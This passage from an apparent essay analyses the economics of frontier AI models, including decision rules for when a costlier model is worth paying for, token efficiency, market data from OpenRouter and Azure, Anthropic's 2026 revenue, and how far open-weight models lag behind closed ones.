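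The results on quality are more striking. They cover only the analytical and writing tasks.

| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 |
| --- | --- |
| People without AI | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3–3.7 |
| Strongest models alone | 5–6 |
| People with weaker models | About 4.3 |
| People with the strongest models | About 4.3 |

Merali concludes that people lowered the quality of the strongest models' work towards their own level. The trial doesn't quite show that, because he collected the models' unaided answers separately. Some participants may never have seen a draft as good as those answers, perhaps because they gave the model only part of the task. Either way, they earned less than they could have, since the strongest models' unaided answers would typically have earned the $15 bonus.

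The trial's findings are limited because the models worked in a plain chat window with few tools, the tasks were short, and none of the models was newer than 2025. Later agents can open files, run programs and check their own results, so people may now have fewer chances to hinder them.

If people stop rewriting models' output, the return to capability could rise suddenly. A company whose staff rewrite everything might see no improvement in quality from a better model, while one that used the output directly would gain about half a grade for every tenfold increase in computing power. But Merali's written tasks came with nearly all the information needed, which makes them unusually easy to hand over to a model. On Epoch AI's longer tasks, even the leading models of November 2026 fell short of the standard for an employee. An average grade also barely reflects rare but serious mistakes, which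 are a good reason to keep a reviewer. A company could have its staff look for such mistakes without rewriting the rest.

### How fast organisations change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think that AI will transform society and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. But they expect the speed of that transformation to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the models improve. Changing who reviews what is a small example of this adjustment.

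They contrast this with two other views. Some people expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle, while others treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues cite Amodei's essay as an example of the first view. That is only partly fair, since Amodei includes laws, habits and government behaviour among the limits he describes. He disagrees with Kapoor and colleagues mainly about how long those limits will last.

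Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where a sceptic might say that AI will find new drugs quickly but that clinical trials will still take years. They agree, but go on to ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the tests and whether regulators could approve drugs in a different way.

The answers would also change how much better AI is worth. Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test. AI that made discovery instant would cut the total from ten years to seven, so drugs would arrive about 1.4 times as fast. If reforms had already halved the testing time, the same AI would cut the total from 6.5 years to 3.5, which is almost 1.9 times as fast. Faster trials would make a better model more valuable, just as more physical capacity did in the saturation formula.

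AI might also help with the reforms. It could design trials that need fewer patients, or find the steps in an approval process that add delay without adding safety. A new company can organise its work around AI from the start, so progress doesn't have to wait for every old company to change. Still, new companies have to follow the same laws, and a model that designs a better approval process can't make a government adopt it.

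Current evidence doesn't show that organisations are always the main obstacle. Kording and Marinescu cite a report in which only 5% of firms had successfully introduced AI tools built for their own business, while 40% had introduced general-purpose ones. Slow organisations could explain this gap, but so could models that weren't yet good enough, and more capable models might need less adapting. The jump in completed projects on the Remote Labor Index came from new models and better software around them, not from reorganisation by clients. Kapoor and colleagues themselves report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by frontier agents, which reflects a limit in the agents' capability.

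Merali's results suggest how the two kinds of limit interact. Changing how people worked with the models would have brought little benefit until the models could write better reports than the participants. After that, upgrading the models further did not improve quality while people kept working in the same way. A company in that position might reasonably decide that better models aren't worth paying for, then find after it reorganises that they are.

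## When the strongest model is worth its price

A company choosing between two models needs to know how much more often the better one succeeds, what success and failure are worth, and how much more it costs. Suppose a model does a job properly with probability p. Success brings in V, failure loses L, and the attempt costs c. On average, the company gains

p × V − (1 − p) × L − c

If the weaker model has success rate p1 and cost c1, and the stronger one has p2 and c2, the stronger model is the better buy when

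(p2 − p1) × (V + L) > c2 − c1

V and L appear together because turning a failure into a success gains V and avoids L. The table applies the rule to two invented tasks.

| | Routing a customer's email | Reviewing a contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of success (V) | $0.50 | $2,000 |
| Loss from failure (L) | $2 | $20,000 |
| Weaker model | 96% success for $0.01 | 80% success for $2 |
| Stronger model | 98% success for $0.10 | 90% success for $27 |
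| What the extra successes are worth | 0.02 × $2.50 = $0.05 | 0.10 × $22,000 = $2,200 |
| Extra cost | $0.09 | $25 |

Upgrading the email system would lose four cents a message, or $40,000 on a million messages. For the contract, the extra ten points of reliability are worth 88 times what they cost.

The rule only compares the two models with each other. A firm that relied on the stronger model's contract reviews would still lose $227 per contract on average, because one in ten failures costs $20,000. The model would have to succeed about 91% of the time to be worth using without a lawyer's check.

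An upgrade is justified when V + L is at least the extra cost divided by the increase in success rate. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point below GPT-6 Astra on the company's Intelligence Index in September and cost $0.72 per task, compared with $3.26 for Astra. If one point meant one more success in every 100 tasks, Astra would be worth the extra $2.54 only when V + L was above $254. Index points are only a rough guide to success rates, though, and the gap may be very different on a buyer's own work.

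### The price of an error

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) uses a similar rule. It calls V + L the price of error, the amount a buyer would pay to avoid one mistake, and adds a price for each minute of waiting. They tested three reasoning models and three others on 500 of the hardest questions in a mathematics benchmark. The reasoning models made far fewer mistakes but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to ten times as long.

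If waiting cost nothing, the reasoning models were the better buy once an error cost more than $0.20 (the paper's abstract gives $0.01). An error that takes five minutes to redo costs more than $0.20 if the person redoing the work is paid over $2.40 an hour. But when a minute of delay cost $10, reasoning models generally won only if an error cost more than $100.

Zellinger and Thomson conclude that anyone automating meaningful human work should usually use the most powerful model available. Their argument is based on questions that cost between $0.01 and $0.10 each, so it may not apply to agents that cost many dollars per task.

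The price of an error can also be hard to estimate. For a medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson start from an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 and estimate that one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a payout, which gives $333 per error. That is the cost to the doctor or the insurer, and it leaves out the harm to patients who never sue. A hospital that counted this harm would have reason to pay much more for accuracy.

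### Checking and trying again

If someone catches every failure before it does any damage, the buyer can simply try again. When attempts are independent, a model that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average. If each attempt costs c to run and k to check, then

cost per completed task = (c + k) / p

Suppose a weak model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while a strong one costs $3 and succeeds 90% of the time.

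| Cost of each check | Weak model, per completed task | Strong model, per completed task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $2.00 | $3.33 |
| $1.50 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $10 | $22.00 | $14.44 |

The weak model is cheaper if a computer can check the work for free. If someone who costs $60 an hour spends ten minutes on each check, every check costs $10, and the strong model is much cheaper overall because the buyer pays for fewer checks. Even if the weak model were free, its checks would cost $20 per completed task.

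Erol, El and colleagues (2025) proposed this measure, without the cost of checking, in *Cost-of-Pass*. Some problems are beyond a model however often it tries, so they assumed the buyer could hire a human expert whenever that was cheaper. For adding two-digit numbers, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost about 400 times as much per correct answer as the small Llama-3.1-8B. On problems from a mathematics competition, a buyer would have spent $2.85 per problem with o1 and an expert, compared with $15.33 with Llama-3.1-8B and an expert. These models are now old, but the calculation works for any pair.

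The formula can badly mislead a buyer who knows only a model's average success rate. Zellinger and Thomson object that repeated attempts at the same question are not independent, and METR's data show the same for longer tasks. In the extreme case, the weak model in the table would always succeed at half the jobs and always fail at the rest, so retrying would never help.

The buyer could then send only the failures to the strong model, an arrangement called a cascade. If the strong model can do all the easy jobs and 80% of the others, the cascade costs $2.78 per completed job when checks are free, compared with $3.33 for using the strong model on every job. If each check costs $10, the cascade is more expensive, at $19.44 compared with $14.44, because half the jobs need two checks.

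Cascades often have the weak model judge its own answers, which costs little but may be inaccurate. In Zellinger and Thomson's tests, the large model alone generally beat a cascade once an error cost more than $0.10, assuming delays cost nothing. The exception was a cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B, which was worse at mathematics than a smaller model from the same family but unusually good at recognising its own mistakes. That cascade remained the better choice in most cases even when an error cost $10,000. However, Llama 3.1 405B also graded the answers in the experiment, which may have slightly inflated its results.

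*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a case where automatic checking made a cheap model the best choice. The task was a 20-disk puzzle that takes just over a million moves, and the system had a model answer each step several times and vote. GPT-4.1 mini had by far the lowest expected cost, although it had neither the lowest price per token nor the lowest error rate. Running every step even once or twice on a more expensive reasoning model would have cost more than all of GPT-4.1 mini's extra votes.

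### Can an expensive model cost less?

Goedecke argues that strong models are often cheaper because buyers pay per token, not per solution. If a model costs five times as much per token but needs a tenth of the tokens, it halves the bill. In general, a model that costs r times as much per token saves money only if it uses less than 1/r of the tokens.

A stronger model can be cheaper per correct answer even when each token costs more. *OckBench* (2025), a test of how efficiently models reason, compared two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The small one averaged 116,200 tokens per problem and got 21.5% right, while the large one averaged 26,200 tokens and got 67.5% right. That is about 540,000 tokens per correct answer for the small model and 39,000 for the large one, so the large model would be cheaper per correct answer unless its price per token was more than about 14 times as high.

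The evidence from comparisons between frontier models is mixed. GPT-6 Astra launched at 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to use less than 40% as many tokens to save money. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that it used about a third as many on coding tasks, where it cost roughly the same as Sol and scored two points higher. On the general Intelligence Index, the two models scored the same, and Astra's token savings did not offset its higher price. By contrast, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens as Fable 5 and cost 20% more per task, even though Anthropic had cut the price of rereading stored text by 75%.

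Goedecke cites research that supports a weaker version of the claim. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 software problems. On average, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. The models that used more tokens overall also used more on the 230 problems that every model solved, so some models are simply more wasteful. Kimi-K2 had the highest cost and the lowest accuracy, and it used about two million more tokens on the problems that no model solved than on those that every model did. A buyer therefore has to measure the cost of finished work, because the price list doesn't show which models are wasteful.

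### What Fable 5.2 costs per task

Claude Fable 5.2, a strong model, costs more per token and uses more tokens than most models. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists an average of $26.54 and 44.1 minutes per Intelligence Index task at the highest effort setting, compared with a median time of 12.9 minutes for comparable models. Fable's token prices are four times the median, and it wrote 275 million tokens during the tests, nearly four times the median of 72.8 million.

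Fable 5.1 cost only $3.76 per task in September, but the two figures are not comparable because Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in between. It added scientific research tasks for agents and coding tasks that count as successes only if a project's maintainer would merge the change. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists token prices 20% lower than Fable 5.1's, but cost per task also depends heavily on the tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that over the summer, Opus 5 cost $2.34 per task on the old index as a whole but $17.79 on its office-work component.

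The decision rule gives an idea of when Fable 5.2 is worth $26.54 per task. Fable scores 65 on the new index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57, matching GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of Astra's cost per task. If eight index points meant eight more successes in 100 tasks, Fable would be worth its price whenever V + L was above about $330, even if Sol were free. If someone who costs $60 an hour had to sit idle for the full 44 minutes, that threshold would rise to about $880. V + L exceeds $880 for many legal and engineering tasks but for few customer emails.

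Buyers can also pay to wait less. Mowshowitz notes that Fable 5.2 runs 2.5 times as fast at double the price. On an average index task, that would save about 26 minutes for an extra $26.54, so the extra speed is worth buying if a minute of waiting costs the buyer more than about a dollar.

Turning down the effort setting also saves money. Across Fable 5.1's five settings, token use varied elevenfold and the score ranged from 58 to 66. The last step, from 65 to 66, added $1.04 per task, so by the same rough conversion of points into successes, it was worth taking only when V + L exceeded $104. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as worthwhile only at high effort and less efficient at medium and low, so a buyer who wants to spend less may do better with a different model.

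*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that hidden reasoning typically accounted for about 95% of the cost of the tokens reasoning models generated, and that higher effort often brought only small gains in accuracy. It describes heavy reasoning as inefficient for tasks such as looking up facts, routing messages or formatting text. But small gains are hard to measure. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) compared request settings for the same model on 30 competition problems, with five attempts at each. The difference in accuracy was 1.3 percentage points, which could have been luck, but the data were also consistent with a gain of up to 4.7 points. At the stakes in the contract example, a gain of 4.7 points would be worth over $1,000 per contract.

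### When the buyer doesn't know how hard the job is

All these calculations assume that the buyer knows the success rates and the stakes. Goedecke also argues that buyers usually don't, because the fault they report often hides more serious ones.

Bai and colleagues provide some indirect support. Experts' estimates of how long each software problem would take a person predicted the number of tokens models used only weakly (a rank correlation of 0.32). About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. Models' forecasts of their own token use were also poor. They were consistently too low and had a correlation of at most 0.39 with the true figures. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) is more encouraging, since it found that a cheap trial run could predict what a new coding task would cost. But buyers can't tell from a cost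 forecast whether a stronger model would find something that a weaker one would miss.

The decision rule can also account for hidden problems. Suppose 5% of routine-looking bug reports conceal a fault worth $10,000 to fix, and a strong model would detect half of these faults while a weak one would detect none. The strong model is then worth an extra $250 per report (0.05 × 0.5 × $10,000), even if both models fix the visible bug equally well. If it costs $25 more per report, its benefit covers that cost if at least one report in 200 conceals such a fault.

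A company could try to measure this by running the strong model on a sample of its jobs. Finding nothing in 100 jobs would suggest that the model makes such a discovery less than 3% of the time. But if each discovery is worth $10,000, a rate of 0.25% would already cover the extra $25 per job. To be reasonably sure the rate was below that, the company would need about 1,200 jobs without a discovery, which would cost an extra $30,000. Goedecke's argument is therefore strongest where hidden faults are rare but very expensive, because a small trial will probably miss them. It is weak for the mechanical work that Goedecke exempts, where there is little to discover.

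Goedecke compares choosing a model with hiring, and advises technology companies to employ the smartest people and rent the smartest models they can afford. But companies don't ask their brilliant engineers to sort the post, and switching models between tasks is much easier than hiring a different person for each one.

### When the strongest model does worse

If the stronger model succeeds less often, p2 − p1 is negative, and no stakes are high enough to justify paying more for it. This happened in the invoice test that the World Economic Forum published. Rui Yang Teo ran four combinations of models on the same 44 invoices. The premium combination resolved 91% of them without human help, while a budget one resolved 95% and a mid-priced one resolved all of them.

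That is 40, 42 and 44 invoices. If the premium and mid-priced systems were equally good, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that all four of their disagreements favoured the same system, so the ranking could be luck. Teo acknowledges that the sample is small. The failures are more informative than the totals. All of them came from checking for duplicates, which meant weighing five competing rules at once. The strongest model hedged on borderline matches that a more constrained model flagged.

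The consequences of hedging depend on how the system handles doubtful invoices. Checking one might take a clerk a few minutes, whereas paying a $10,000 invoice twice could cost the company $10,000. The mid-priced combination didn't need to hedge in this test, but the invoices had clearly defined errors. A model that hedges might do better on ambiguous ones.

The test also shows that saving money on one model can raise the cost of using another. When Teo kept the premium model for reasoning but used a cheaper one to read the documents, the premium model used about 68% more computation per invoice because it first had to clean up messy text.

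A more expensive model can also do worse on difficult office work. In July, Claude Opus 5 beat Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' office-work test and cost 20% less per task. Its lead of 146 Elo points corresponds to winning about 70% of direct comparisons.

Mowshowitz thinks Fable 5.2 is mainly worth using for hard tasks. This fits the decision rule fairly well, since p2 − p1 is close to zero for his ordinary uses. He prefers Opus 5.5 for editing and considers it better at that than Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2's large gain on the Remote Labor Index impresses him most, and he takes it as proof that the model can handle tasks that were previously impossible. For those tasks, p1 is near zero, so retrying with a cheaper model won't help.

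The companies that sell these models give similar advice, and neither recommends its most expensive model for everything. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most tasks, smaller models for simple high-volume work such as classification, and Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical projects. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* likewise presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work.

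Mowshowitz thinks this advice makes sense for anyone who uses a lot of tokens. For smaller amounts of work, he would rather not think hard about models and effort settings. Subscribers who stay within their usage limit pay nothing extra for the stronger model, so c2 − c1 is zero and even a tiny improvement is worth having if the answer doesn't take too long.

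## What buyers of AI choose

Companies that build AI into their own software usually buy it through an API (a connection that lets one program send requests to another) and pay for every token. They can see what each request costs, which subscribers rarely can, so their purchases are evidence of how much they think extra capability is worth.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied these purchases on two platforms in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models from different companies through one account. It handled over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, and it publishes prices, token counts for each model and a sample of requests sorted by purpose. The data from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, cover individual firms from July 2023 to June 2025. Demirer and colleagues compared models using an earlier version of Artificial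 Analysis' Intelligence Index, on which the best model of December 2025 scored a little over 70 out of 100.

### How much capability people buy

Programmers on OpenRouter used the most capable models on average, with a mean score of 51 over 30 days in November and December 2025, compared with 47 for science, 37 for trivia and 32 for translation. People also used mostly models well below the frontier for role-play. Across all uses, only about a tenth of tokens came from models that scored above 60. Demirer and colleagues conclude that for many purposes, the extra intelligence of frontier models doesn't seem to justify their prices.

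However, a tenth of the tokens can account for a much larger share of spending. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives typical prices per million input tokens of $5 for a frontier model, $2 for a mid-tier one and $0.20 for a small one. At those prices, if frontier models supplied 10% of tokens and mid-tier models supplied the rest, frontier models would account for 22% of spending. If small models supplied the rest, the frontier share would be 74%.

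The prices developers paid also didn't match the stakes of the work very closely. They paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank higher in search results) but only $0.16 for legal work, even though a legal mistake usually does more harm than a badly ranked web page. Perhaps much of the legal work was routine document sorting, or a few large users pulled the average down.

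In 2025, buyers of AI as a group chose better models over lower prices. The median token came from a model that scored 30 in January and from one that scored 44 in December, while the average price stayed close to $1 per million input tokens and between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Over two years, the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 had fallen roughly a thousandfold, so buyers could have kept the old quality and saved nearly all their money.

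This is good evidence that customers valued the improvement, but weaker evidence that they would have paid more for it. Developers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners, tend to launch each new version at about the same price as the last. Claude 4 Sonnet, for instance, cost nearly the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Customers can therefore often switch because they think the new model is better, without having to decide whether it is worth a higher price.

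New models also differed in where their customers came from. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rival models hardly fell. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model from Google, seemed to add new demand. A model that sells $1 billion of tokens but takes $900 million of that from its predecessor adds only $100 million in revenue to help recover its training cost. It may still be worth training if those customers would otherwise have left for a competitor.

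### The discount on open-weight models

Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model and sell access to it, so several companies often compete to offer the same one. By December 2025, OpenRouter listed 90 such companies, up from 27 a year earlier.

Despite the discount, closed models handled most of the tokens. Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that the open share stayed below 30%, but in their data it rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. They attribute the fall to the popularity of closed models from Elon Musk's xAI, especially Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model that one popular app offered for free. So open models lost share partly to a closed model that was also cheap, not just to more intelligent ones.

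Buyers may notice differences that the benchmark scores don't measure. Some may also worry about privacy or want better customer support. *State of AI* (2026), an industry study of OpenRouter's data, suggests that many nearly free models go unused because they are not quite reliable or don't suit any particular job. Paying for a more reliable model can make sense even when its tokens are expensive. If an open model does a ten-cent task for one cent but fails two percentage points more often, it costs more overall once a failure costs more than $4.50.

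Intelligence alone accounted for about 10% of the variation in prices between models, so a model's price is a poor guide to its benchmark score. Price and benchmark score were also poor guides to what GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.5 could finish.

### Do lower prices raise total spending?

In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines could lead people to burn more coal, because they found more uses for cheaper power. Many people in the AI industry expect the same to happen with tokens. Whether lower prices raise total spending depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. The table shows what happens when the price halves and nothing else changes.

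| Elasticity | Tokens bought | Total spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as many | Falls by 29% |
| 1 | 2 times as many | Stays the same |
| 1.11 | 2.16 times as many | Rises by 8% |
| 2 | 4 times as many | Doubles |

Spending rises only if the elasticity is above 1. The elasticity is hard to measure because better models tend to have both higher prices and more customers, which can make it look as if buyers don't mind paying more. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies that sold the same open-weight model on the same day. Their preferred estimate is 1.11, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5.

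They see little scope for falling prices to raise total spending in the short run, because this estimate includes customers who switch between sellers. Suppose ten companies each sell 100 million tokens a day. One halves its price and its daily sales rise to 216 million, but 100 million of the increase comes from the other nine, so the whole market grows by only 1.6%. OpenRouter also sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically, so part of the measured response doesn't reflect customers' decisions.

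Demirer and colleagues don't rule out a larger response over several years. A firm may need months to design a product around cheap tokens, which a study of daily price changes can't capture. The estimate also holds the model constant, whereas a better model can increase demand by making new kinds of work possible. A rise in spending after a price cut therefore doesn't show that the cut caused it.

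### What OpenRouter and Azure leave out

OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, often at young companies, and its data overrepresent programming. The data exclude chatbot subscriptions and tokens bought directly from AI labs. Large firms have a good reason to buy directly, because OpenRouter adds a fee of about 5%. The data also exclude discounts for text that a model has already processed, which can be large for coding agents.

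Azure's customers probably include more established firms, but during the study it sold mainly OpenAI's models and none of Anthropic's. Over half of the firms in its data used only one model in a given month. Most of the others put more than 90% of their use into one model, so few of them seem to have chosen a model task by task. A firm that relies on one model may pay for a frontier model on easy work because one hard job requires it, or leave a valuable job undone because its model can't do it.

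Neither dataset measures the quality of the work. Both also leave out the laboratories' own use of their models, which may include a lot of work by the strongest ones.

### Prices and revenue in 2026

By mid-2026, many buyers were worried about the cost of AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) relayed a consultant's account of a client who had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, the head of Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential".

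Prices fell sharply in September. Mills (2026) reported in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* that OpenAI said GPT-6 Sol and Luna would cut costs for its top business customers by 50% from the previous versions, and that Anthropic said Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. xAI had released a model whose main selling point was its low price, but lost much of that advantage within a day.

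Token prices for the most expensive models rose with GPT-6 Astra and fell with Fable 5.2. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. It also reports that a standard index of market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, which is roughly the change from two equally large sellers to five.

OpenRouter was handling more than 190 trillion tokens a week by late October, according to the Christensen Institute's *Are frontier AI models overshooting the Job to Be Done?* That is more in one week than Demirer and colleagues counted for nearly all of 2025. Total spending on the platform would have shrunk only if the average price had fallen by about 99%. Some of the growth may come from customers who used to buy elsewhere, and agents use far more tokens per job than chatbots do.

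Mills also cites a report by the trading firm Citadel Securities, which says cheaper tokens are increasing total spending on AI. Spending has plausibly increased, but it is harder to attribute the increase to lower prices, because models also improved a great deal in the same period.

Revenue shows more directly whether customers are paying for frontier models. Anthropic filed an S-1, the document that a US company must publish before selling shares to the public, in October. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, compares its quarterly revenue with press reports for the most recent quarter:

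| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth from the previous quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | $4.7 billion | – |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 147% |
| Third | $16.8 billion | 45% |

Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter. Operating profit is what remains after paying for research and serving customers, so Anthropic was covering its current training costs by then. OpenAI was far from doing so in 2025, when it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to leaked accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

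Williams considers it possible that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) instead thinks growth slowed because Anthropic's models had become less attractive than its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Opus, and GPT-6 Astra was impressive. If this is right, buyers still cared about quality in the third quarter, but they paid for a lead over other models, so a laboratory could keep improving its models and still lose customers.

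Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Anthropic's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). By 31 October it was about $81 billion, according to a later filing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It rose by at most 25% in those three months, so growth hadn't recovered by then. Fable 5.2 came out nine days later, too late to affect these figures.

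The same filing lists $900.9 billion in future commitments, nearly all for computing. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030, or about $108 billion a year. Its revenue would have to grow by a third to pay those bills, before salaries and other costs. The computing will serve customers as well as train models, so the total isn't a forecast of training costs.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

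A laboratory can charge extra for a new model only until a cheaper one matches it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

Epoch AI puts the average lag of open models since January at four months, or 8 ECI points. These two measures can change differently. If a laboratory releases a model that is ten points better, the gap in points grows by ten that day, but the gap in time doesn't change until developers of open models have had time to respond. A buyer who wants the best available model therefore cares about the gap in points, while a laboratory deciding how long it can charge a premium cares more about the gap in time.

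The size of the gap between closed and open models also depends on the tests. When Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index in October, the gap between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12. The new version relies mainly on private tests, which developers can't prepare for as easily. On it, the best closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 and the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. Fable 5.2 has since scored 65, which would put Kimi 19 points behind if Kimi's score hasn't changed.

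An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a similar difference. Open models trailed by about four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers of open models may be tuning them to well-known tests, so the public results probably overstate how well these models handle unfamiliar work. But Artificial Analysis also made its tests harder, and harder tests can spread models further apart even if no one tuned models to the old ones.

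Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to estimate that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's. A 4.4-month lag implies that, at any given time, closed models can finish tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. Buyers whose tasks are slightly too long for open models gain a lot from this advantage, while those with hour-long tasks gain little.

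The gap between open models and the leading ones has also closed before and then reopened. According to SemiAnalysis, open models caught up with GPT-4o in December 2024, while OpenAI had been making GPT-4 cheaper and faster instead of more intelligent. Reasoning models then moved the frontier forward again. A narrow gap may mean that open developers have learned to keep up, or only that the leaders have been working on something other than intelligence.

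### Shrinking returns to training

Cheap models might also catch up because returns to computing power shrink, as Gundlach and colleagues describe in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. Their formula for test loss and the assumptions in MIT's research brief on the paper allow a rough calculation. In it, two developers each start with a $1,000 training run. One keeps that budget, and the other multiplies it by 3.6 every year. Better algorithms double what both get from their computing power every eight months, and better chips add another doubling every two years.

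| Years from the start | Cost of the frontier training run | Loss of the $1,000 model | Loss of the frontier model | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | $47,000 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $605,000 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $366 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $221 billion | 1.73 | 1.70 | 0.03 |

The gap is widest after a little over three years and then shrinks. By year 15, the frontier developer is spending $221 billion on an advantage of 0.03. If customers can't notice the difference, they won't pay enough extra to cover the cost. In this account, a developer has to recover its spending while its lead is still large, and would do well to stop raising its budget before it gets that high.

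However, the cheap model falls further behind in time even as the gap in loss shrinks. After ten years it matches what the frontier model could do at a little over five, and after 15 years it matches the frontier model at about eight. If what customers want depends on tiny differences in loss, as it might in very long tasks, the frontier model could remain far more valuable. The same could be true in competitive settings, where a small advantage over an opponent can decide the outcome. The paper's uncertainty about newer training methods also applies to this calculation.

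Open-weight models are catching up much faster than this calculation predicts, partly because their developers spend far more than $1,000. They still seem to spend much less than the leaders. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports a 63-fold gap in training costs between US and Chinese firms, and attributes it to better model designs. Another possible reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. If followers save money this way, their cheaper models depend on the leader having paid to develop the stronger one, so the leader bears most of the cost of progress and keeps only part of the benefit.

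### Have frontier models overshot?

The business scholar Clayton Christensen argued that leading companies often improve a product beyond what most customers can use in order to please their most demanding customers, who pay the most. Simpler, cheaper products then attract everyone else and improve until they can serve the demanding customers too. In the Christensen Institute's article, Chris Selland suggests that this may be happening to frontier AI and points to a World Cup forecasting system he built without needing a large model.

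Advisor Perspectives (2026) published a similar argument by Gautam Mukunda, who expects frontier companies to be left with the most demanding users and the highest costs. Cheap products took years to catch up in Christensen's studies of disk drives, but they take months in AI. Mukunda thinks the leaders' best defence is their customers' inertia. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports that more of the start-ups he backs now begin with smaller or open models. He thinks a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run has to win market share to recover the cost, which is difficult if customers stay with models that are good enough.

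Overshooting would make training harder to pay for even if total demand for AI kept growing, because each customer who moved to a cheaper model would leave the remaining customers to cover more of the cost. A $5 billion training run adds $5 to the cost of each task if customers use the model for a billion tasks, and $50 if they use it for 100 million.

The small share of tokens that went to the best models in 2025 fits this argument, but it would also fit the opposite problem, that no model can yet do a firm's most valuable jobs. On GDPx, even the best model finished fewer than one in five tasks. If a firm has this problem, it will use AI only for its easy jobs, and a cheap model is the right choice for those. The firm looks like an overserved customer in the token data, though it needs a better model. It may suddenly start buying the next frontier model if that model can do its most valuable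 jobs, whereas a firm whose needs are already met will ignore it.

The software developer Martin Alderson thinks 2026 was the first summer when most work by AI agents didn't need a frontier model. He sees two ways for the leading laboratories to protect their profits, either by staying clearly ahead in intelligence or by making their models use so few tokens that the high price per token stops mattering. He takes users' complaints that Fable 5 was too expensive, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, as a sign that neither is guaranteed.

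### Paying for the best coding agent

In Interconnects' *Open and closed models are on different exponentials*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues the opposite about one large group of customers, people whose work depends on coding agents. He argues that they will always pay more for the best agent because they can see how much more they get done. He would pay $2,000 a month for the tools he had in June 2026. If better answers stopped being useful, he expects AI labs to sell speed or efficiency instead.

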